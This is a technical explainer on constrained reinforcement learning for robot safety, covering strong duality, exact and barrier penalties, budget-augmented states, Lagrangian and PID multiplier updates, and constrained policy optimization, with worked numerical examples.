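### Why strong duality doesn't rescue a fixed weight

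A well-known theorem seems to contradict this example. For any weight λ of zero or more, define

g(λ) = max over π of [ R(π) − λ (C(π) − d) ]

where R(π) and C(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π. An eligible policy has a cost of at most d, so the subtracted term can only raise its total. That means g(λ) is never below the best eligible reward. The lowest value of g is therefore the tightest of these upper estimates, and the distance between it and the best eligible reward is the duality gap.

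*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero, a property called strong duality, under two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must stay within the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

Their proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies there is a third whose shares are a blend of theirs, so the graph of achievable costs and rewards has no dents in its upper edge. The coin toss removed the dent in the same way for the three plans. The lowest value of g is 7 with or without the toss, but the toss raises the best eligible expected reward from 6 to 7, which closes the gap. Paternain and colleagues also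 show that the gap stays small for neural networks, provided the network can approximate any policy closely.

In Szepesvári's example, the minimum of g is 0.4, at λ = 1. This equals the best eligible reward, so the theorem holds. But the theorem only concerns the value of the best policy, and every policy scores 0.4 at that weight, so the agent can't use the weight alone to choose a policy. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, but only that same mix is safe if the opponent adapts.

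Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, who also proved the theorem, show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that every policy that solves the constrained problem has the highest weighted total at the best λ. If only one policy has that total, it solves the constrained problem, and a fixed weight is enough. If the constrained problem requires a randomised policy, a fixed weight can't single it out, because the unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution that ties with it.

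In one example, a robot patrols between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at base. Tossing a fair coin at every decision solves the problem, since the robot then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

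Now suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step at base, and rewards weighted λ₁ and λ₂ for each step in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions, since they need two thirds between them. If either weight is above 1, the robot settles in the region with the larger weight and never comes back. If both equal 1, every place earns the same reward, so any behaviour is optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that the task isn't contrived, and a security guard could be given much the same instructions.

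A robot that can count can instead visit the base, spend two steps in the first region, return to base, spend two steps in the second, and repeat. This needs memory but no coin. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide the memory by letting the weights keep changing while the robot operates, so that a region it has neglected becomes more valuable. In a simulation where the robot had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

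### Charging only for the excess

An ordinary penalty charges for every unit of cost, including the units that the limit allows. A planner can instead charge only for the excess:

score = reward − κ · max(0, cost − d)

In the three-plan example, the compromise and the detour now keep their full rewards of 6 and 4, and the shortcut scores 10 − 3κ. For any κ above 4/3, the planner picks the compromise, as it does under the constraint, and raising κ further never makes it switch to the detour. Such a penalty is called exact because a finite factor gives the same answer as the constraint.

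The penalty's sharp corner at the limit lets it match the constraint exactly with a finite factor. Suppose a policy can have any mean cost, each unit of cost earns 2 units of reward, and the limit is again 3. If the penalty is κ times the square of the excess, the best mean cost is 3 + 1/κ. That is 3.1 for κ = 10 and 3.01 for κ = 100, so the policy always exceeds the limit. If the penalty is instead κ times the excess itself, any κ above 2 makes the policy stop at exactly 3. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training methods for constrained problems, gives the general rule that smooth penalties typically match the constraint only as the factor goes to infinity, and that only certain penalties with a corner can match it at a finite factor.

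The threshold of 2 in this example is the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, which measures how much more reward the agent could get if the allowed cost rose by one unit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a penalty factor at least as large as the largest multiplier gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. It is safer to use a factor strictly larger than that multiplier. In Szepesvári's example the multiplier is 1, and κ = 1 gives every q from 0.25 to 1 the same score of 0.4, while any higher κ makes q = 0.25 the only optimum.

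This is consistent with the earlier result, because a penalty on the excess of *expected* cost is not an ordinary reward function. It depends on the policy's average cost, which can't be determined from a single step or episode, so the training algorithm has to estimate that average from a batch of episodes before it can apply the penalty. The calculation is easier when the limit applies to each plan, because the planner can add up a plan's predicted cost and penalise the excess directly.

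Control engineers have long used exact penalties in model predictive control. Their appeal, according to *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, is that the planner meets every limit if possible and otherwise still has a plan to carry out. If the limit applies at each step, each step has its own multiplier. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states that, for the penalty to be exact, the weight on a violation at a given step must be at least as large as that step's multiplier.

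Unfortunately, the designer rarely knows the multiplier in advance. A lemma in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) gives an upper bound. If some policy keeps its expected cost below the limit by a margin δ, then

λ ≤ (best eligible reward − that policy's reward) / δ

In Szepesvári's example, the policy of always staying satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.2 and earns 0.2 less than the optimum, so the bound is 0.2/0.2 = 1, which happens to equal the exact multiplier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the safest known policy has a margin of only 0.01, the bound could be as high as 100.

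Setting the penalty factor κ very high to be safe has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues train each new policy on data collected by the previous one, and they prove that the worst-case error this introduces grows in proportion to κ. They rescale their estimates of reward and cost so that one fixed κ works reasonably well across tasks. *CSPO* adds that large factors make the training signal noisier and the policies too cautious.

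A barrier is a related kind of penalty that starts inside the limit and grows without bound as the policy approaches it. It keeps the policy within the limit but also away from it, and the best policy often lies at the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) point out in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that a fixed barrier therefore changes the solution. Their method moves the barrier back as the policy gets closer.

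The bound above does not apply when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so no policy can have an expected cost strictly below the limit, and Slater's condition fails. In some problems no finite penalty factor works. For example, if reward grows with the square root of expected cost, the best policy under a factor κ has an expected cost of 1/(4κ²). This shrinks as κ grows but never reaches zero, because a small enough increase from zero cost always adds more reward than penalty. In such problems, a finite penalty can enforce a ban on violations only if something prevents the agent from incurring an arbitrarily small positive expected cost.

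### A penalty large enough for a ban

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) gives conditions under which a finite penalty produces the same behaviour as a constraint, and a formula for the size of that penalty. In its setting, the engineer lists the unsafe states and each action has only one possible result.

They also consider irrecoverable states, which are not yet unsafe but from which the agent can no longer avoid a violation. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. They assume that the violation follows within some fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the agent does. For the car, H* is the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

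The agent then trains on a modified problem. Once it enters an unsafe state it stays there forever, receiving −C at every step. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max and the discount factor is γ. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H* steps before the penalty starts, so its value is at most

[ r_max (1 − γ^H*) − C γ^H* ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). The worst safe action therefore beats the best unsafe one if

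C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Longest delay before a violation, H* | Minimum C per step | Total charge at the moment of violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 151 | about 15,100 |

The first threshold is low, mainly because the agent incurs the penalty C forever and also loses all its future reward. The threshold grows quickly with H* because discounting shrinks a distant penalty, while the reward for reckless behaviour is immediate.

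The guarantee applies only if the agent finds the best policy for the modified problem, which requires knowing how the world responds to its actions. Thomas and colleagues extend it to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. The set must always contain the true next state, and the agent must judge each action by the worst state in the set. If some action has a value of at least r_min / (1 − γ) under this test, the agent's choice is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the set may have to be so large that no action reaches this value, and the guarantee no longer applies.

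The tests used four simulated robots, called Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid, which earn reward by moving forward. Falling over, or for Cheetah touching the ground with its head, counted as a violation and ended the episode. The agent imagined ten steps ahead with a group of learned models and calculated the penalty C from the rewards it had seen so far. It matched or exceeded the rewards of four safe learning methods that use no world model, with a fraction of their violations. When C was set by hand instead, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

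These results support the general approach more than the theorem. The agent averaged over its models' predictions because assuming the worst case made it too cautious to explore. It also still violated the constraint during training, when its models were poor and its policy was far from optimal.

### Adding the budget to the state

McMahan and Zhu showed that when a budget has to hold in every episode, a good policy depends on how much of the budget is left. An ordinary penalty can be far more effective once the agent knows how much remains.

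Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, short for "safety augmented", add the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. With no discounting, z starts at d and falls by the cost of each step:

z₀ = d,   zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

The agent receives its usual reward while z is zero or more, and an infinite penalty once z is negative. Any policy with a finite score must keep every episode within the budget, and the best such policy also solves the constrained problem.

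Computers can't train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty n instead. They prove that as n grows, the best achievable score under the finite penalty approaches the best score under the infinite one. However, they warn that in some settings, even a large n may give a policy that is a poor substitute for the one an infinite penalty would give.

McMahan and Zhu use the same extra information but remove the penalty. In each situation, their method deletes any action that could exceed the remaining budget, then solves the rest as an unconstrained problem. They also prove that, unlike in Szepesvári's example, the best policy for such a budget never has to randomise, because an episode that stays under budget can't offset one that exceeds it.

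*Sauté RL* changes the environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues applied it to three standard model-free algorithms and two model-based ones, including PETS, which plans at decision time. In a task of swinging a pendulum upright, every test episode stayed within the budget, though the model-based versions lost some reward. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could also follow a new budget without further training.

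Another experiment used a double pendulum with a budget of 40. Methods that limit average cost met their limit by staying under budget from some starting positions and exceeding it from others. The version that includes the budget in its state avoided this. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that went over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some back, probably because ordinary costs in this task lie between 0 and 1 and much larger values disrupt training. The method doesn't prevent violations while the agent is still learning. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the method to agents that run indefinitely.

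Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, use the cost so far to penalise only episodes that exceed the limit. They subtract λ times the total cost from the return of those episodes. They prove that a large enough λ always gives a policy whose expected cost is within the limit. The proof covers only whether the policy meets the limit, so the policy may earn less reward than it could.

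In a worked example by Jiang and colleagues, a penalty on over-limit episodes needs a smaller weight than an ordinary penalty to change the agent's behaviour. The agent chooses between three routes with a cost limit of 4 and must give each route a probability of at least 0.1. Two routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. An ordinary penalty makes the agent favour the third route only when the weight is above 2.5, while the penalty on over-limit episodes does so above 1. Jiang and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent becomes safe at a lower weight.

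But both penalties then lead to the same policy, which takes the low-cost route 80% of the time. It earns 4 on average at an expected cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8, which doesn't match its own figures). Taking the low-cost route half the time would earn 5.5 at an expected cost of exactly 4. So for maximising reward under an expected-cost limit, this penalty has the same problem as a fixed weight, because the policy jumps from one extreme to the other. The penalty suits a designer who cares about individual episodes that exceed the limit.

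### Penalties when outcomes are uncertain

A planner usually knows only the probability that a plan will break the limit. If an action gains 10 and has a probability p of causing a violation, which carries a penalty of 1,000, its expected score is 10 − 1,000p. An agent whose alternative scores zero therefore takes the action whenever the risk is below 1%. Sootla and colleagues give aircraft landings as a case where a 99% success rate may not be good enough.

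Under a penalty, the risk an agent accepts depends on how much it stands to gain. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent accepts a violation risk of up to 10% for a gain of 100, but only up to 0.1% for a gain of 1. A chance constraint that rules out risks above 0.1% applies the same threshold whatever the gain. Designers can miss this difference because a penalty of 1,000 sounds prohibitive when they imagine a certain violation.

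Small risks add up over many actions. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 per violation and an agent takes 100 actions, each with a gain of 10 and an independent 0.5% risk of a violation. The agent has about a 39% chance of at least one violation, but its expected total score is still 500. Raising the penalty to 100,000 would lower the highest risk the agent accepts for this gain to 0.01% per action, but no finite penalty would lower it to zero.

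Randomness also undermines the formula from Thomas and colleagues, which relied on a clean division between safe and unsafe actions. In an appendix, they sketch a version for uncertain outcomes, meant to separate actions whose risk of ever causing a violation is below p from those whose risk is p or higher. It assumes that the riskier actions cause a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The required penalty has qγ^H − p in its denominator, which must be positive. But they also state that q can't be larger than p, which makes the denominator negative, so the sketch gives no usable penalty as it stands. This isn't very surprising, because if one action has a risk just below p and another just above, their expected penalties are almost equal, and a small difference in reward can reverse the agent's choice.

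An infinite penalty stops the planner from trading risk for reward. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a plan with even a tiny risk scores worse than any plan with none. But if every plan carries some risk, all plans score minus infinity, and a risk of one in a million scores the same as a risk of one in two. The guarantee for *Sauté RL* avoids this case by assuming that some policy has a finite score. In Jiang and colleagues' example with three routes, the rule that each route must have a probability of at least 0.1 gave every policy a score of minus infinity, so they had to drop the rule to include the infinite penalty in the comparison.

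Many learned world models predict the next state as a bell curve, which gives every region some probability, however small. Taken literally, such a model predicts some risk for every plan, even standing still. A planner can ignore probabilities below a threshold, but this turns a ban on any risk into a chance constraint and makes it depend on how accurate the model's small probabilities are. Or the planner can rank plans by risk first and use reward only to break ties, but then it may give up a great deal of reward to lower the risk from one in a million to one in two million.

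## How do Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training?

Designers rarely know the right penalty weight in advance, so Lagrangian methods search for it while the policy trains. They raise the weight λ when the policy's cost exceeds its limit and lower it when the cost is below the limit.

### From a constraint to two alternating updates

With R(π) and C(π) again standing for a policy's expected reward and cost, the method solves

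max over π of  min over λ ≥ 0 of  [ R(π) − λ (C(π) − d) ]

This is the constrained problem in another form. If C(π) exceeds the limit d, raising λ lowers the total without bound, so the inner minimum is minus infinity. If C(π) is within the limit, the total is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals R(π). The outer maximization therefore gives the policy with the most reward among those within the limit.

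An algorithm can't test every λ against every policy, so it takes turns:

1. Holding λ fixed, it changes the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases R(π) − λC(π). The term λd drops out because it doesn't depend on the policy.
2. It runs the policy, measures the average episode cost Ĉ, and updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)).

Each update adds the excess cost, multiplied by the step size η, to λ. The update has this sign because λ is chosen to minimize the total, and raising λ lowers the total whenever cost is over the limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the method as these two alternating steps.

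Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) make two changes in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They train separate networks to estimate future reward and future cost, because λ may change too quickly for one network to track the combined score. They also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't cause a huge change to the policy. At λ = 3, for example, reward gets a quarter of the weight and cost gets three quarters.

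### Four updates by hand

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01, λ starts at 0, and four successive measurements give costs of 60, 45, 30 and 20.

| Measured cost | Excess over 25 | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| 45 | 20 | +0.20 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 5 | +0.05 | 0.60 |
| 20 | −5 | −0.05 | 0.55 |

The multiplier λ is still rising at the third measurement, although the cost has already halved. After the fourth measurement, the policy is within its limit, but λ is 0.55, the same as when the cost was 45. If the cost stayed at 20, λ would need 11 more updates to return to zero. Until then, the policy would give up reward for more safety than the limit requires.

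### Why the cost overshoots

λ is a running total of past excess, so it keeps growing for as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost gets back down to it. By then λ is too high, and the cost keeps falling. The reverse happens on the way up.

A made-up model of training shows the full cycle. Suppose the right penalty weight λ is 0.5 and each policy update changes the cost by 20 × (0.5 − λ), so the cost rises by 10 per update when there is no penalty. Starting from a cost of 25 and λ = 0, with the same step size of 0.01, the cost reaches 47 after three policy updates. It falls below 25 at the seventh update, when λ is about 1, twice the right value. It reaches a low of about 3 at the tenth. By the fourteenth, the cost is back above 25 with λ at zero, and the cycle repeats.

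Real training usually has some damping, which this model lacks. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that the two updates together behave like a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The damping comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions, and when the curvature is weak, the swings can last a long time. Stooke and colleagues, who build on this analysis, saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

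A larger step size makes the swings smaller and faster. In tests with Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, Stooke and colleagues found that a large enough step size removed the swings but also reduced reward. The multiplier then jumped between extremes, so in some updates the robot learned almost nothing about its task.

### Adding the present error and its trend

Control engineers have a standard remedy for this kind of lag, the PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues recognised the usual λ update as an integral term on its own and added the other two:

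λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D max(0, Ĉ − Ĉ_previous)),   with e = Ĉ − d

Here I is the running total of the excess e. The algorithm never lets I fall below zero, and the engineer chooses the three K values. K_I serves the same purpose as η.

The proportional term K_P e depends on the current excess, so it starts to shrink as soon as the cost starts to fall. In the made-up model, adding this term with K_P = 0.03 lowers the peak cost from 47 to 37, and the cost then settles close to 25 within about ten updates. The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero at a cost of exactly 25. Without the integral term, nothing would hold λ at 0.5, and the cost would settle near 42.

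The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the policy breaks the limit. Suppose the cost rises from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, with a running total of zero and both K_P and K_D set to 0.03. The proportional term contributes −0.15 and the derivative term contributes 0.30, so the penalty weight is 0.15 while the policy is still within the limit. The derivative term ignores falling costs, so it never makes the agent less cautious.

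Stooke and colleagues tested the method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They measured safety during training by adding up the excess cost over every update. With a proportional term, Doggo reached combinations of high reward and low total excess that the plain method didn't reach at any step size they tried. The total excess fell on all four tasks in this comparison, over a wide range of step sizes. In another Doggo task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. These were the best results on Safety Gym in 2020.

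All Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the scale of the reward. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same but the right λ becomes ten times larger, so the old settings no longer suit the problem. Stooke and colleagues also addressed this, by rescaling the cost's contribution to each policy update to match the size of the reward's. Training then went almost identically whether they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

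In their later paper on adding the remaining budget to the state, Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between the PID version and a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. PID control seems to be good at reducing oscillation, but not every task has enough oscillation for this to matter.

### The quadratic term

The augmented Lagrangian is an older way to steady the search. It adds a penalty on the square of the excess to the usual multiplier term. When the constraint is active, the amount subtracted from reward is

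λ (C − d) + (ρ/2) (C − d)²

where ρ sets the strength of the quadratic part. Take the earlier problem in which each unit of cost earns 2 units of reward and the limit is 3. Under the plain Lagrangian, the best policy has the highest possible cost when λ is below 2 and zero cost when λ is above 2, so small errors in λ cause violent swings. With ρ = 10 and λ = 0, the augmented version picks a cost of 3.2. Adding ρ times the excess to λ raises it to 2, and the next policy stops at exactly 3. A quadratic penalty alone would always leave some excess, but here λ supplies the weight that removes it.

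The quadratic term and the proportional term do nearly the same thing. The slope of the expression above is λ + ρ(C − d), so each extra unit of cost is penalized by the accumulated multiplier plus a multiple of the present excess, as in a proportional-integral controller with K_P = ρ. Stooke and colleagues prefer their own version partly because the quadratic penalty introduces an extra curvature term that can weaken the damping. But their λ already includes the proportional part, and multiplying it out gives the same term. The practical advantage of their version is that it keeps the policy's objective in its ordinary form.

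In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that Lagrangian methods act only after a violation. They instead use a barrier with weight 1/(τd), where τ is a fixed setting and d is the room left before the limit. For τ = 10, the weight is 0.02 with 5 units of room and 1 with 0.1 units. The weight stops growing close to the limit, so the penalty stays finite even when the policy crosses it. The objection is a little overstated, because a multiplier built up earlier still applies inside the limit, as it does at a cost of 20 in the hand-worked run, but it is fair for a policy that approaches the limit for the first time, when λ is zero.

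### When the limit is zero

If d = 0, the update becomes λ ← λ + ηĈ. Cost is never negative, so λ can never fall. With the same four measurements as before, λ goes to 0.60, 1.05, 1.35 and 1.55. If the policy then incurs no further cost, λ stays at 1.55 for the rest of training, even if a lower weight would allow more reward.

The result therefore depends on choices that should matter little. A step size of 0.001 would leave λ at 0.155 after the same four measurements, and a starting value of 5 would keep it from ever falling below 5. A robot that has many accidents early in training also keeps the resulting penalty weight until training ends. Wagner and colleagues make this criticism, noting that small multipliers can permit unsafe behaviour and large ones can make the agent permanently too cautious. A multiplier that is too small keeps growing while violations continue, but training may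 end before it is large enough.

PID control helps little here. The proportional term can shrink as violations become rarer, but the running total can't. When Wagner and colleagues tested the PID method with a limit of zero, its average reward was negative on four of seven tasks, and on those four it still averaged between 13 and 34 units of cost per episode. They also tested a range of methods with a limit of 15, which lets a multiplier fall again. On the easier tasks, the policies mostly incurred cost up to that limit without gaining much more reward.

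Another response is to let λ grow until safety always takes priority. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a sufficient size for its own algorithm:

λ > R_max / [ (1 − γ) γ^T H P ]

R_max is the largest reward per step, γ the discount factor, T the number of steps, H the smallest difference between two cost values, and P the smallest probability of reaching any state that appears in the data. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 100, H = 1 and P = 0.01, λ must exceed about 27,000. Under Stooke and colleagues' rescaling, reward would then have less than 1/27,000 of the weight in the policy's objective. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) warns that very large multipliers can make learning unstable, and both papers cap λ.

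### What convergence guarantees

Under suitable assumptions, which can be demanding, Lagrangian methods converge to a policy whose expected cost is within the limit. Wagner and colleagues note that the proof for one early method requires every local optimum to satisfy the constraint. Otherwise, training could stop at a policy that exceeds the limit but that no small change improves.

These proofs guarantee little about safety during training. Stooke and colleagues point out that the proofs rely on updating λ more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. *AutoCost* (2023) describes the resulting policies as safe only asymptotically, with no guarantee at each training step. This may be acceptable for a robot that learns in a simulator, but it isn't for one that learns among people.

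A limit on average cost also doesn't cap the cost of any single episode. Sootla and colleagues measured episode costs during training on a version of the Car robot's goal task. The plain Lagrangian method averaged 16.7, but a tenth of its episodes cost 51 or more. The PID version had a lower average of 13.7, but one in a hundred of its episodes cost at least 83, compared with 64 for the plain method.

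Some researchers try to get closer to safety in every state by giving each state its own multiplier λ, which can be high beside a hazard and low on open floor. A network supplies these values because there are too many states to list. Adjusting the network for one state also changes λ in similar states, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this amplifies the oscillations that already occur with a single multiplier.

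### Diffusion policies

Most of the policies above choose actions from a bell curve around one preferred action. This is a problem when a robot can pass a hazard on the left or the right, because a bell curve that covers both routes is centred on the hazard. A diffusion policy can represent both routes. It starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps, much as an image generator produces a picture.

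Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, use the Lagrangian to guide that refinement. For each action a in state s, they define

L(s, a) = −Q(s, a) + λ (Q_c(s, a) − h)

where Q and Q_c are learned estimates of the reward and cost to come, and h is the limit. The policy should choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−L/β), where a smaller β concentrates the choice on the best actions. At each refinement step, a network moves the action towards lower L.

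Using the plain Lagrangian in this way made training unstable. Early estimates of Q and Q_c are bumpy, so their slopes are unreliable, and every swing in λ changes the whole surface that the policy descends. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace L with its augmented version. The quadratic term smooths the surface near the limit and makes actions far over the limit much less likely, which steadies λ.

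Their agent refines each action in five steps and averages six separate cost estimates. They tested it with ten random seeds on Safety Gym navigation tasks and on simulated robots with speed limits. It met the cost limit on every task with competitive reward. The Lagrangian baselines that learn from stored experience also used six cost estimates, so that feature doesn't explain the difference. Adding the quadratic term to a Gaussian policy did not consistently improve results. The term's strength, ρ, worked best between 0.5 and 2, since smaller values left training unstable and larger ones confined the policy to a few actions. On Safety Gym, training took about 2.7 times as long as with a standard Lagrangian method.

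Cheng and colleagues also present a theorem that the quadratic term leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof assumes that when λ is positive, every action the best policy might take has a cost estimate exactly at the limit. A limit on average cost doesn't imply this, because some actions can be over the limit and others under it. With λ = 2 and ρ = 1, the quadratic term adds 50 to L for an action 10 units over the limit but only 0.5 for an action 1 unit under, which changes how often the policy picks each. The experiments support the method, but it probably solves a slightly different problem from the original.

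### Robot models that take images and language

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express the safety requirements for such a model as costs in a CMDP, search for situations that provoke many kinds of unsafe behaviour, train the model under the constraints with a Lagrangian method, and test the result. The search matters because λ rises only in response to violations that occur in training. If a hazard never comes up, it adds nothing to the measured cost, so the penalty does not train the model to avoid it.

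In the tests, a simulated robot moved around and handled objects in long household-style tasks, choosing from 20 possible actions. *SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in the cost of safety violations compared with FLaRe, the strongest earlier method, and a 3.85% gain in task success. About a sixth of FLaRe's violation cost therefore remained.

*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce limits while the robot is operating. It is right about the missing mechanism, since λ has no effect after training. But calling the method a reward penalty overlooks that λ adapts during training.

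*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a learned estimate of which situations are still safe instead of constantly trading reward against cost. The model pursues reward inside this safe region and focuses on recovery near its edge. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, violation cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. These gains suggest that some of SafeVLA's remaining violations weren't necessary to complete the tasks.

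Neither SafeVLA's costs nor its multiplier depend on a world model. *SafeDojo* instead constrains the future costs that its video world model predicts.

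## How does constrained policy optimization keep each update within the limit?

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) predicts how each possible change to the policy would affect its cost, then picks from the changes that should keep the policy within the limit. Lagrangian methods, by contrast, raise the penalty after a policy has exceeded its limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind to guarantee "near-constraint satisfaction" at every update. With the usual settings, however, the guaranteed upper bound on cost is higher than the cost any policy could incur.

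### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

To find the best policy within the limit, an algorithm would need to know the expected cost of every candidate, but it only has data from the current policy, πₖ. CPO bridges this gap with the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the extra cost the agent should expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows πₖ, compared with following πₖ from the start. If turning left beside a hazard leads to two more steps inside it than πₖ averages from that spot, turning left there has an advantage of about 2. The predicted cost of a new policy π is

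C(π) ≈ C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

The actions in this average come from the new policy, but the states are the ones πₖ visits. The formula would be exact if the states came from the new policy too. Instead, it leaves out how changing the policy changes which states the agent visits. For example, a robot that turns left more often also spends more time on the left side of the floor, where there may be more hazards.

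This error is small when the two policies are similar, so CPO searches only within a trust region around πₖ, an idea taken from trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The region contains the policies whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from πₖ, averaged over the states that πₖ visits, is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01, and *RECREG* (2026), a paper on shielding agents from unsafe actions, runs CPO with the same value. If a policy picks one number from a bell curve of fixed width, a divergence of 0.01 lets the centre move by about 14% of a standard deviation.

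### One update, step by step

1. The algorithm runs πₖ for a batch of episodes and measures how far the average cost is above the limit. This excess, c, is negative if the policy has room to spare.
2. From the same batch, it estimates how quickly reward and cost change as each parameter of the network changes. These are the gradients g and b. It also estimates a matrix H, which describes how quickly the KL divergence grows.
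3. It looks for the change x in the parameters that solves a simplified problem: maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.
4. If a solution exists, it proposes a change in the direction H⁻¹(g − λb), where λ is the weight on cost.
5. If no change in the trust region brings the predicted cost down to the limit, it ignores reward and takes the step that reduces predicted cost the most, x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b. This is the recovery step.
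6. It checks the proposal by line search. If the batch suggests that the new policy would break the cost limit or leave the trust region, the algorithm shortens the step and checks again.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the line search as a check against the local approximations of reward and cost. The algorithm doesn't run the new policy before accepting it, so the line search can catch errors from simplifying the problem but not errors in the batch itself.

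Suppose a policy has two parameters and the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Changing the parameters by (x, y) changes predicted reward by 4x + 3y and predicted cost by 10x, and the cost limit is 25.

| Current cost | Proposed change (x, y) | Predicted new cost | Change in reward | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.80, 0.60) | 23 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 22 | (0.30, 0.95) | 25 | +4.1 | 0.31 |
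| 28 | (−0.30, 0.95) | 25 | +1.7 | 0.49 |
| 40 | (−1, 0) | 30 | −4.0 | recovery |

When the policy's cost is 15, the step that most increases reward stays within the limit. At 28, the policy is over the limit, but one step can bring it back within the limit and still increase reward. At 40, no single step can bring it within the limit, so constrained policy optimization (CPO) gives up 4 units of reward to reduce cost as fast as it can.

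CPO calculates λ afresh at each update, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts the previous value. Achiam and colleagues showed why this can matter in a task where a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrow strip. Under a Lagrangian method, the robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around update 350. Its cost then rose sharply because λ couldn't increase fast enough. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. With a fixed penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

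### How far one update can exceed the limit

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's expected discounted cost satisfies

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The term ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. If ε = 1, then in some state the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost by one unit, such as one extra step inside a hazard.

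The second term allows for the change in which states the agent visits. A KL divergence of δ can change the action probabilities by at most √(δ/2) on average. These differences build up over an episode, so the shares of time spent in different states can change by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times as much. Multiplying by ε gives the largest error in cost per step, and dividing by 1 − γ converts that into total discounted cost.

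With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the allowance is

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400

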